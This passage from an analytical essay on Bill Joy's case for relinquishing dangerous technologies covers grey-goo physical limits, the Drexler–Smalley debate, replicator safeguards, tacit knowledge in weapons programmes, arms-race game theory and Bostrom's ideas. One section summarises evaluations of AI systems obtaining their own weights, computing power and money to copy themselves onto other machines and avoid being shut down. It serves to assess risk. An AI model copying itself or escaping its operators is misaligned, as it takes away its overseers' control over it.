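The 69 billion machines would together be about the size of a grain of sand. Nearly all the danger would come in the following day, when the machines would need enormous amounts of raw material to keep copying themselves. Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before they outweighed the planet.

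The result also depends on the copying time. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall estimated that a simple system would need about 28 hours to copy itself. At that speed, 106 doublings would take four months instead of 29 hours.

A replicator outside the bottle would have a harder job, because it would have to find and process its own raw materials. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that even bacteria depend on the food web around them. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly, and that replicators probably have to trade speed for generality. He also thinks there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice.

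Progress on larger machines has been slow too. Drexler's book reports that in 1981 a NASA scientist expected self-replicating robots within twenty years. Toth-Fejel replied to Joy in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000) that nobody had built von Neumann's self-replicating machine in the half century since he described it. Factories use robots to make robots, but a complete replicator would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply those factories.

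### Energy, materials and heat

Joy quoted Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start this "grey goo" scenario.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. He considered a machine of 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. If nothing got in their way, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

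Self-replicating machines released in one place and travelling at wind speed would take about a month to cover the Earth. If they were released from ten thousand evenly spaced sites, they would take six hours. Distance therefore offers some protection against a laboratory accident but little against a well-prepared attack.

The machines would also need energy. The best fuel available is living matter on land, which holds at least ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunshine provides. Ordinary rock holds far too little, so grey goo would not consume the planet. It might not even consume the whole biosphere, because diamond-like machines store more energy than the biomass used to build them.

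Some chemical elements would be scarce. The designs Freitas examined contained 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while a human body contains 0.2 percent. Gathering enough sulphur could make copying 19 to 41 times slower. This limit is less certain than the others because a different design might need less sulphur.

The strictest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that the machines would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. Applied to all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, this comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth became 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than before, or roughly 500 times the power people use today. Getting rid of the heat at that rate would take

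5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and monitors would notice them sooner. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about twelve days.

The 20 months is a rough figure. The 100 million joules applies to each kilogram of finished machine, and Freitas calculated that a kilogram of living matter contains only enough carbon for about 0.23 kilograms of machine, so counting only the finished machines would cut the time to between four and five months. The limit also depends on how much heat the machines give off. Drexler thought a thousandfold reduction in heat was possible in theory, which could allow the last doubling to take less than twenty minutes without boiling the Earth's water, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this reduction.

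Freitas concluded that people could detect every scenario he examined at an early stage. Detection would help only if they also had a defence ready, and some of the defences he proposed are fleets of microscopic robots that do not exist. The warning would be shortest for "grey dust", solar-powered machines that use carbon dioxide from the air. These could spread from 1 percent of the sky to all of it in about three and a half hours.

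Freitas thought such machines would take a long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to appear by accident. He still proposed an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, though not on simulating them. This is a narrow form of the relinquishment Joy wanted.

### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Freitas assumed that somebody could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that this was impossible. Freitas and Merkle quote his conclusion: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

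Smalley had two objections to the assembler's arms. The first was the problem of fat fingers. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and he thought an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, there would not be enough room for them all. The second was the problem of sticky fingers, since an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off. An account by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, quotes Smalley as saying that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

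Drexler answered in an April 2003 open letter published by the Foresight Institute. He said his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) bring reactive molecules together without gripping every atom. An assembler would hold a molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against the right spot. Stickiness would not be a problem if the molecule bonded more strongly to the product than to the tool. In *Toward closure* (July 2003), Drexler wrote that Smalley had apparently withdrawn his claim that building with atom-by-atom control was impossible.

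The debate ended with an exchange in the chemistry magazine C&EN in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes need water, so a machine using them could not make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. They would work more like a factory, with conveyors carrying molecules to tools that pressed them together. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way.

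The claim about water was weak. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints a letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Chemists had also been using enzymes in solvents other than water since the 1980s. Smalley's question about which reactions an assembler would use was much better. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things, but not that a dry, diamond-like machine could build almost anything. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, speeds or error rates such systems would achieve.

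Smalley also worried that talk of danger would reduce public support for nanotechnology. This may explain why he joined the debate, but it doesn't affect whether his chemical objections were correct. If they were correct, Drexler's cheap manufacturing would be impossible, as would grey goo.

### Factories without free-living replicators

In 1986 Drexler expected replicating assemblers to copy themselves until there were tons of them, and then build other products. By 2004 he thought manufacturers would not need such assemblers. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he proposed fixed factories in which tiny specialised machines make small parts and larger machines put them together. He argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that this would be simpler and more efficient than using self-replicating machines.

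Such a factory could make the parts for a second factory, and the two could make the parts for two more, so output could still grow exponentially. But none of the machines inside could leave, find fuel and raw materials, and reproduce. A free-living replicator would have to carry the equipment to do all of this, and a manufacturer would have no reason to pay for that equipment.

This is a good reply to Joy's fear of an accident, but not to his fear of an attack. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might deliberately build runaway replicators, though it would be difficult. They considered other misuses of molecular manufacturing a more serious danger, and a factory that could make almost anything could presumably make weapons.

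The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government in July 2004. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate concerns, such as the effects of inhaling manufactured nanoparticles. Their conclusion applied to the foreseeable future and did not prove that such machines could never exist.

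Since then, "nanotechnology" has mostly meant work other than building assemblers. A later edition of *Engines of Creation* describes how researchers relabelled existing work as nanotechnology and how the United States launched a multibillion-dollar programme in 2001. Most of the money went into materials, electronics and medicine. Physicists can position single atoms on a surface. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that they could program to make any of four versions of a product. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

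### Rules for safe replicators

The Foresight Institute drew up safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology after a workshop in 1999. The main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can ensure this by making the machines depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. For example, Freitas and Merkle describe a replicator that works only in a bath of special chemicals. The guidelines also discourage designs that could evolve and call for ways to trace replicating devices.

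Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture goes further by storing no plan in the machines themselves. A bacterium carries its own instructions in its DNA, so it can reproduce wherever it finds food. In Merkle's design, a central computer would broadcast one instruction at a time, and all the machines in the vat would carry it out. Switching off the computer would stop every machine, and a machine that escaped from the vat would receive no further instructions.

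Evolution could undermine such safeguards if copying errors produced a machine that no longer needed the special fuel or the broadcast. Designers could guard against this by encrypting the instructions so that any single error would make them unreadable. Toth-Fejel thought it would be fairly easy to make mutations impossible, but nobody has a working replicator to test this on.

These rules would make accidents much less likely if engineers followed them. Someone who wanted a weapon would leave the safeguards out, so Drexler also proposed defensive shields. When Joy reread *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years, he found some of its safeguards naive.

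### Whether knowledge is enough

Joy's main worry about genetic engineering was that somebody might create a new plague, by accident or on purpose. This would not require a breakthrough like the assembler. Natural limits also apply to organisms, since a disease eventually runs short of people who can catch it and modified microbes have to compete with wild ones. Mirror-image bacteria might escape some of these limits, and even an ordinary disease can kill a great many people before it reaches them.

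When Joy claims that "knowledge alone" would be enough, he treats knowledge as something people can write down and copy. But much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice or from someone who already has the skill. In a 1995 paper, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that tacit knowledge mattered even for nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union needed four years after the war to test its first bomb, although its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Britain took until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

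Past biological weapons programmes had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet scientists struggled to transfer work between their own sites, even with written instructions and experienced staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, killed people with a chemical weapon, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone.

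These cases show that money and published information were not enough at the time, but there are few of them, and most took place in secret organisations that were bad at sharing what their members learned. Biology has also become easier since then, because companies now sell equipment and services that replace some of the skilled work. In 2002 American virologists announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. This supports Joy's claim that a dangerous organism can be made without rare materials. But Kathleen Vogel, who studied the experiment, found that it depended on practical skills that the published description did not convey.

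An AI system might supply some of this missing skill, because it can answer questions as problems arise. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. About half could use mid-2025 AI systems as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

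These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would almost double it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no benefit.

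About 94 percent of the novices failed, with or without AI, which may be the more important result for Joy's claim. Information on a screen was not enough for most of them. But nine novices succeeded within one summer, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer or recruit somebody with experience. The trial did not test the whole process of producing and using a weapon, which would be harder.

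Newer AI systems may help more. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. The statement about uplift is the company's own assessment, and it is consistent with the trial because it concerns a stronger model and people with more resources than the novices had. By October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial using that year's models.

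### AI systems that copy themselves

Joy considered runaway copying on computer networks little more than a nuisance, because at worst it would disable machines or bring down a network. That was reasonable in 2000, when self-spreading programs were simple viruses and worms. An AI system that could copy itself to new computers and keep working there would be harder to stop.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills this would require. A system has to obtain money, computing power and its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), install the weights on another computer, and keep the copy running. The best system tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine for the hardest versions of the tasks. In December 2025 the institute reported that success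 rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

The tests use simplified environments and mostly examine one skill at a time. If each of the four stages had a 60 percent chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt, a system would have only about a 13 percent chance of completing all four. It could try again after a failure, but somebody might notice. The systems also had trouble passing computing companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. These results predate the strongest models of 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

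Even a very capable AI system would need hardware as well as knowledge to copy itself. The weights are easy to copy, but running a leading model takes expensive chips, and each working copy would need more of them. The system would have to rent or steal that computing power, which would give data centre owners a chance to notice and shut it down.

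## The arguments for and against relinquishment

Joy and some of his best-known critics agreed that self-replicating technology was possible and dangerous. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) called the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos shortsighted for doubting it, although both men opposed relinquishment. The main dispute was about whether people could give up such technologies and what they would lose by trying.

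### Joy's argument

Joy told much of his essay as a personal story, but his argument has seven steps:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying machine or organism can become many.
2. Individuals and small groups could cause a disaster with them, because they would need knowledge rather than large facilities or rare materials.
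3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons in guarded laboratories.
4. People therefore face a serious risk of extinction.
5. They cannot escape it by leaving Earth.
6. They cannot build shields that would protect them in time without creating new dangers.
7. The only realistic choice left is to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

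The third step matters because a government can order its own weapons laboratory to stop, while a company that stops may lose its customers to a rival. Joy added that nobody profits from publicising the dangers.

For the fourth step, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both figures are personal judgements. The argument would still matter if the true risk were far lower, but it would justify a smaller sacrifice.

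Some people had proposed colonising the galaxy with self-copying probes. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, which would be nearly everyone. He also thought the colonists might bring the same dangers with them.

Joy's case against shields began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a national shield was nonsense. A leaky shield would be even less useful against something that copies itself, because the few that got through could replace everything the shield destroyed. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

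That is a fair worry about Drexler's shield, but Joy went further and claimed that developing any such shield would be at least as dangerous as the technology it was meant to stop. This claim is too broad, because a vaccine or an air filter can protect people from a disease while being far less dangerous than the disease.

Joy argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his argument depends on whether he considered every viable one. He considered leaving Earth and building shields, and his critics proposed other options. They also applied his own test to relinquishment, which required him to show that it was both achievable and desirable.

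### The passages from Kaczynski

Joy used to hand friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage by Theodore Kaczynski, and watch their reaction when they learned who wrote it. He condemned Kaczynski's attacks without reservation, but argued that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his reasoning.

In the first half of the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society becomes too complicated for people to run. This happens without anyone handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it. In the second half, a small elite controls the machines and might kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, or keep them contented and purposeless, like domestic animals.

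Toth-Fejel complained that Joy accepted Kaczynski's premises too readily. He argued that people can choose how far to depend on machines, as the Amish do, and that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could use that understanding to make people more intelligent. Limiting dependence on machines is more practical for a religious community than for a company or an army, which may lose to a rival that accepts the machines' advice. But Toth-Fejel was right that Kaczynski left out the possibilities between rule by machines and rule by a tiny elite. Moravec, whom Joy also quoted, expected robot industries to price people out of land and energy, but he thought taxes on those industries could support everyone in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

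The case for relinquishment does not depend on Kaczynski's passage, which describes a gradual loss of control without any accident, attack or self-replication. Joy also thought the Industrial Revolution had improved life immeasurably, and he rejected Kaczynski's proposal to abolish industrial society.

### Verification, transparency and an oath

Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but not impossible. The difficulty depends on how closely the forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear weapons were relatively easy to monitor because military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

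Inspectors would therefore need access to companies' laboratories and computer networks, on a scale nobody had tried before. Joy expected strong resistance, because people would lose some of their privacy and companies some of their secrets. He suggested new intellectual property protections so that companies could admit inspectors without losing their inventions.

He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, had already called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

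Joy didn't say who would decide which knowledge was too dangerous or what would happen to people who pursued it anyway. He presented the essay as the start of a discussion and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside the Pugwash conferences on arms control.

### Competition between states

Vinge argued in 1993 that governments could not prevent the singularity even if they all understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a state that held back would only fall behind. He expected competition to defeat built-in safety rules as well, because a machine with strict rules would be less capable than one without them. He did think people could influence how the singularity began, though he wasn't sure what they should do.

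A simple game shows when competition has this effect. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race to develop a technology. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one develops it, that state gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 6. But if either state develops the technology, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with −100 instead.

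A state that races alone can therefore expect

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

A state gains by breaking mutual restraint only if this is more than 6, which means p must be below 4/110, or about 3.6 percent. The table's last column shows how sure a state must be that the other will restrain itself before restraint becomes its better choice.

| Chance of disaster | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race | Both restrain | Trust needed |
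|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | No amount is enough |
| 1% | 8.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 6 | No amount is enough |
| 3% | 6.7 | −1.1 | 2.8 | 6 | No amount is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −3.1 | 0.7 | 6 | 72% |
| 10% | −1.0 | −8.2 | −4.6 | 6 | 34% |

When the chance of disaster is between zero and 3.6 percent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Above 3.6 percent, neither state wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep. However, if one state races, the other still does better by racing too at any chance of disaster below 100 percent, because the first state has already exposed the world to the danger and staying out only adds a disadvantage. A state that expects the other to race will therefore race even when the chance of disaster is 10 percent.

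Vinge's conclusion follows if the states think the danger is small or distrust each other, but not if they share his "deadly fear" and can check on each other. Verification is therefore much more important than Vinge allowed. The states also have to agree about the danger. If one puts it at 10 percent and the other at 2 percent, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too.

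In the game, a second racer does not make disaster more likely, but in practice rivals in a hurry may neglect safety. If one developer creates a 5 percent risk of disaster and a second would raise the total risk above about 8.6 percent, the second state does better by staying out. The game also has no penalties for breaking the agreement. At a 1 percent risk, a state gains 2.9 by breaking it, so a penalty of more than 5.8 would deter a state that had a 50 percent chance of being caught.

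Real states also choose repeatedly and can make promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from conditional ones, which depend on what others do. An unconditional promise of restraint leaves a state exposed in this game. The state is better protected if it promises restraint only as long as the other state shows it, provided it can detect a breach in time.

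The model also omits other factors that make restraint harder. Real competitions involve many states, as well as companies that may ignore the national interest. The payoffs are also invented. If each state's loss from disaster were only 20 instead of 100, a state would gain by breaking the agreement at any risk below about 13 percent.

### Driving the work underground

Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) answered Joy's *Wired* essay six months later. Kurzweil argued that banning a broad field such as nanotechnology would push the work underground, where nobody would regulate it and terrorists might end up with the only experts. He also thought that giving up a whole field was untenable. Nanotechnology, for example, is the inevitable result of many projects that make things smaller for different reasons.

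Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski to show how closely the benefits and dangers of technology are connected. Kaczynski argued in the passage that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the rest. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil accepted this argument but wanted to keep the whole system because he thought the benefits outweighed the dangers.

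The warning about underground work is strongest for technologies that need few resources. A secret group cannot easily build a chip factory, recruit openly or learn from published research, so a ban would do much to slow work that needs these things. The difficulty for Joy is that relinquishment is most urgent if knowledge alone is enough to cause a disaster, which is also when it would be very hard to enforce. A need for skilled teams and expensive equipment would make it easier to enforce but less urgent.

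Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific capabilities rather than banning whole fields. His examples were the rules against machines that can reproduce in the wild or that carry their own copying instructions. This partly answers the problem of entanglement, because factories and hospitals have little use for machines that can reproduce in the wild.

Joy and Kurzweil may have disagreed less than it seems. Kurzweil thought Joy wanted to halt whole fields, but Joy wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. He never said exactly which research he would give up.

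Narrow rules still need enforcement, and Kurzweil relied on regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance to provide it. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, saying the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected a much stronger response to anything deadly.

The comparison with computer viruses is of little help in judging the worst case. Defenders usually write a patch after a virus has infected some machines, and the owners can then restore their files from backups. People killed by an engineered disease cannot be brought back, so relying on early failures to improve the defences would be much less satisfactory.

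### What people would lose

In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More objected to relinquishment on moral and practical grounds. His practical objection was that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, health and military power. If only responsible people gave them up, he argued, the most dangerous people would be left with the most powerful tools. He thought even fine-grained relinquishment would restrain only those willing to accept it, so open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

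In his moral argument, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might save them from eternal punishment. Such reasoning supports relinquishment only if people would give up little by it. More thought they would give up a great deal, because genetics and nanotechnology might cure diseases and even ageing, which he called a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time.

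About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as generously as possible to More's side, that relinquishment delayed a cure for every cause of death by ten years. About 600 million people would die because of the delay, or about 7 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, relinquishment would be worth the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. If future generations also counted, a much smaller reduction would be enough. If the cure might never come, or relinquishment would probably fail, a larger reduction would be needed.

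Joy and More also disagreed about values. More thought relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and growth above mere survival. But extinction would also end the search for knowledge, so this is a reason to accept some risk, not to ignore it.

Joy thought people would lose less from relinquishment than More supposed. He drew on the writer Jacques Attali to describe near-immortality as only one possible utopia, alongside liberty, equality and fraternity, and cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. This might persuade someone who already has a comfortable life, but it is a weak answer to someone with cancer whose treatment might depend on the forbidden research.

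### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had left society out of his forecast, which they called tunnel vision. They said futurists take the first step on a path and then count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though nothing could interrupt them.

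In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) gave nuclear power as their main example of society slowing a technology. They recalled that in 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century; the actual number was about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and rising doubts about safety had greatly slowed the industry's growth. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance within a few years. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but faced costs in the hundreds of millions after the maize contaminated other crops.

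Society and technology shape each other, and Brown and Duguid looked to laws, professional bodies, consumer pressure and new institutions to restrain technology. They thought Joy relied too much on the conscience of individual scientists. They also warned against exaggerating a danger. Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain. Exaggerated fears of new technology might likewise make civil liberties seem dispensable.

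These examples show that a powerful industry can lose momentum. But the opponents of nuclear power and modified crops knew what they were opposing, and people can't boycott a laboratory they don't know exists. Many of nuclear power's opponents were also reacting to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while Joy feared technologies whose first serious accident might wipe out humanity.

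Brown and Duguid's technical reassurances have aged less well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language or common sense of a five-year-old, and that talking machines avoided the full complexity of human speech. AI systems can now hold long conversations and write working programs. Their point about institutions does not depend on those claims, and they never said that restraints on technology would work by themselves. They argued that warnings such as Joy's can be "self-unfulfilling" because they persuade people to act, which would mean that Joy was helping to create the restraints he could not see.

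### Whether anyone could check

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that verification was the fatal problem for relinquishing AI. He pointed out that international bodies had struggled to stop Iran and North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons, even though these require a few known technologies and large facilities. Human-level AI might be reached in many ways, and he wrote that researchers could work on it in a garage.

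He also argued that Joy's oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their scientists honour it if AI mattered to national defence, and private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even sincere scientists would have trouble keeping it because they could not tell which discoveries would later lead to dangerous machines.

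The objections to the oath are good, but leading AI research no longer resembles work in a garage. The largest sites now each use the equivalent of about a million advanced chips, so inspectors could find them more easily than a small laboratory. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the largest clusters should need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. Such controls would need constant tightening. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years.

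McGinnis proposed instead that the government support "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide by itself to harm people. Panels of scientists would choose which projects to fund, as they do for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. He argued that machines would not automatically inherit the drive for power that evolution gave to animals, and that indifference to people would be easier to correct than malice. If friendly systems kept a lead, they could also help guard against dangerous ones.

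In the two-state game, this plan amounts to reducing the chance of disaster, p. If the states are going to race anyway, cutting p from 10 percent to 3 percent clearly helps, because it raises each state's expected result from −4.6 to 2.8. But if the states had been restraining themselves, the same cut could make things worse. Trusted restraint is stable at 10 percent and gives each state 6, but at 3 percent each is tempted to race, and both may end up with 2.8. Partial progress on safety can therefore weaken an agreement unless its members also strengthen the penalties.

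### The order of inventions and the most optimistic developer

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, later proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones come first. It doesn't require preventing any technology forever. If a dangerous technology would arrive five years before the defence against it, with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each of those years, closing the gap would avoid a risk of nearly 10 percent.

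Bostrom's approach draws on both sides. Like More, he wanted faster work on defences, but he also saw value in delaying the threats. This requires telling defences from threats in advance, which can be hard. Research on how a virus spreads can help both vaccine makers and attackers, and Joy worried that Drexler's defensive shield might itself be dangerous.

Bostrom's second idea is the unilateralist's curse, which he set out with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about the result. Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a technology that would do more harm than good. If each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly judging it safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

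1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

Nobody in this example has bad intentions, so More's worry about leaving technology to hateful people covers only part of the danger. An oath that leaves each scientist to follow their own judgement would not solve the problem. Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position should give weight to the others' views, for example by following the majority.

The same calculation can be used to argue against bans. If any one of ten regulators could veto a beneficial technology, and each had a 10 percent chance of mistakenly judging it dangerous, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would block it. The effect is weaker in both cases if the decision-makers rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

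### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's third idea resembles Joy's fear of disasters that anyone with the right knowledge could cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagined a world in which anybody could make a nuclear explosion from simple household materials. This turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand.

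He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

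Bostrom thought that giving up technology in general was a very unpromising solution, though limiting particular technologies might help. Without such limits, protection against a technology that anyone could misuse might require extremely effective policing. He described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of forbidden work. He argued that the system's possible benefits should be weighed against its obvious dangers, but he did not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis was true or that governments should build the system now.

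The system would have to work almost perfectly. If one person in a million wanted to use such a technology, about 8,000 people worldwide would want to, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. If the computers also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, that would be about 800,000 innocent people.

Joy and Kurzweil both accepted some loss of privacy, but this would be far more than either described. It could also create a different catastrophe, because a government able to detect every dangerous experiment could also detect every attempt to remove it from power. The philosopher Toby Ord calls one such outcome a "world in chains", which *AI acceleration* describes as a global regime whose surveillance and indoctrination make resistance impossible.

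*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, argues that faster progress may be safer in the long run, partly because it shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, the total risk is about 39 percent over fifty years but less than 10 percent over ten. Halting progress in the middle of such a stage could therefore be a mistake.

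This argument applies to a danger that continues until people develop something better. It does not apply to a danger that comes from the act of invention, such as an experiment that might go wrong the first time, because faster progress does not reduce that risk. It is also not an objection to relinquishing a technology before anyone has built it, if the ban holds.

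## Technologies that have been given up, and how well that held

Governments and scientists have tried several times to hold a technology back, and those attempts give some evidence about whether a ban would hold. For each attempt, it helps to know what they gave up, who stood to gain by continuing, whether anyone could detect cheating, how long the restraint lasted, and why.

### The Baruch Plan

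Early in 1946 an American committee advised by Oppenheimer proposed that countries hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The agency would control uranium mining and run the plants that made bomb material, while countries would keep only the safer uses of nuclear technology. Joy describes this proposal as a form of relinquishment by nation-states.

When every country may enrich uranium, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. The proposal avoided this problem by allowing only the agency to enrich uranium, so any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

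Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

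Joy repeats the historian Richard Rhodes's view that the punishments Baruch attached to the plan doomed it, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and the plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make one. So a good method of verification was not enough. Nobody ever tried the controls, so the plan's failure doesn't show whether they would have caught a country that cheated.

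### Biological weapons

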